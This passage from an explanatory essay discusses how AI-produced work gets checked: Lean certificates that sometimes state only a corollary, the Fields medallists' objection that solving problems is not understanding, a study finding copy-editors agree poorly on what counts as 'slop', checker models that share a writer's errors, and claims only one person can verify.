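Having code doesn't always mean that Lean has checked the main result. Of 290 theorems with code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code doesn't prove the conjecture. OpenAI never said otherwise, and Buzzard suspects that it published before all the formal proofs were ready. For many of the remaining papers, nobody had yet done all the tests he recommends, although he saw no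 reason to expect failures.

OpenAI had been more thorough in August, when it announced solutions to ten open problems. Each came with a Lean certificate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*, and the computing for all ten cost about $2,000. At that price, readers can reasonably expect a company to formally prove its main theorem or say clearly which result its code proves.

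### Correct proofs and understanding

Some mathematicians think that even careful proof-checking misses the point of their subject. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

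A famous problem used to be a good test of new ideas, because nobody could solve it without them. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, until students could learn it from a textbook. The medallists complain that AI companies rush to announce results without isolating the new methods or citing earlier work properly. They fear that deciding ever faster whether statements are true or false could damage the conditions in which new ideas develop.

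More than 7,000 people had signed within a week. Tim Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, explained on his blog why he had not. In one of the replies in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any one person to absorb, and it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces.

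The example supports Nguyen's point about length better than the one about understanding. No single person understood the whole classification, but each of its hundred or so contributors understood a part and could explain it to the rest. However, nobody has to understand any part of a formal proof that a model wrote.

How much this matters depends on why someone wants the theorem. An engineer who needs to know that a method never fails can use a machine-checked proof that nobody understands, but a mathematician who hopes to solve the next problem needs the idea behind it. The medallists' objection applies equally to a human who publishes a correct proof and refuses to explain it, so it is a reason to ask for explanations, whoever or whatever found the proof. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reports that when Axiom's system solves a problem, mathematicians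 write an explanation to go with the formal proof.

Some enthusiasts now want AI to formalise all known mathematics as fast as possible. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support a careful, coordinated effort but expect a hasty one to waste resources and probably do lasting damage. For instance, thousands of theorems could come to depend on a badly chosen definition before anyone read it.

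### Text that is true but empty

The briefing on scans might include this sentence: "Waiting times depend on staffing, equipment and demand, and each of these deserves careful attention." It would pass any fact check, but the manager already knew it.

People often call a text "slop" when they think AI produced it. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) examined whether slop can be measured. They asked 19 people, including writers, journalists, linguists and philosophers, what makes a text slop, and sorted the answers into seven qualities. Two concern usefulness: how much information a text contains for its length, and whether that information is relevant. The others are factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, poor coherence and unsuitable tone.

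Three professional copy-editors then read news articles and short answers to search queries. They first judged whether each text was slop overall, then highlighted the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so Shaib and colleagues could compare their judgments.

The editors highlighted similar passages, with 64% to 80% overlap depending on the pair, but they agreed little better than chance on which texts were slop. On Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance agreement, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. Kappa can look too low when one answer is much more common than the other, as it was here, but a measure that allows for this gave only 0.07 to 0.21.

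The same adjusted measure shows which faults the editors could agree on:

| Fault | Agreement (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Factual errors | 0.75 |
| Bias | 0.73 |
| Too little information for the length | 0.55 |
| Poor coherence | 0.51 |
| Irrelevance | 0.24 |
| Unsuitable tone | 0.24 |
| Repetitive or formulaic structure | 0.15 |

The experts had mentioned irrelevance more often than any other fault, but it was among the faults the editors agreed on least. This makes sense because relevance depends on the reader. A paragraph explaining what a scanner does would be useless to the manager but helpful to a new member of the hospital's board.

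Shaib and colleagues also found that capable reasoning models could not reliably identify slop. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, so that result may no longer hold. But a better model can't remove the editors' disagreement about which texts are slop, and as long as people disagree, nobody can say exactly how accurate a slop detector is.

An editor can still use the parts that people agree on. An author can check and answer a criticism like "Your third paragraph repeats the first", but not "this is slop". Specific criticism also works for text by people, and one of the articles in which the editors marked signs of slop had a human author.

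### Checkers that share the writer's mistakes

Much of this checking now relies on AI models, which may have learned the same falsehoods from the same websites as the model that wrote the text. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 claims, of which 20 are false, and a second model catches 90% of the errors it doesn't share. If it shares none of them, two false claims remain. If it shares half of them, it misses those ten and one of the others, so eleven remain. An institution that multiplies the two models' error rates, as if their errors were independent, will therefore overestimate how accurate the text is.

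A checker from another company may share fewer of the writer's mistakes, which is a good reason to use models from different companies, as Fox and colleagues did. Comparing the text with a source outside any model, such as a recording, a database or a phone call to the museum, is safer still. Databases can share errors if they copy from one another, but *Hallucination Detector* recommends searching several, because an invented reference that happens to resemble an entry in one is less likely to match entries in the others.

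Lean's kernel only applies rules, so a model's false beliefs don't affect how it checks a proof. But models often translate the theorem into Lean as well as prove it. If a model gets the problem wrong in the paper, it may misstate the theorem in the same way in Lean, and then the paper, the Lean statement and the proof will all agree. That is another reason for a person to read the statement.

### Claims that only one person can check

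No database or second model can verify a claim when only one person knows whether it is true. The veterans' accounts of what they saw are claims of this kind, as are many ordinary statements about private facts. For example, an engineer may write in a report that she rejected a cheaper design because the joints worried her, and if she wrote nothing down at the time, nobody else can confirm it.

Judgements are harder still to check, because there may be no fact to look up. A head nurse writes that an applicant was the most careful of the twelve trainees she has supervised. The hospital can confirm that she supervised twelve trainees, including the applicant. It can't check the comparison, and another supervisor might have ranked the trainees differently.

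If the nurse had a model write the letter from a few notes, "most careful" might be her opinion or a stock phrase the model supplied. To find out, the hospital can phone her and ask what the applicant did that the other eleven didn't. Reading the letter more closely or asking another model won't show whether the phrase reflects her opinion.
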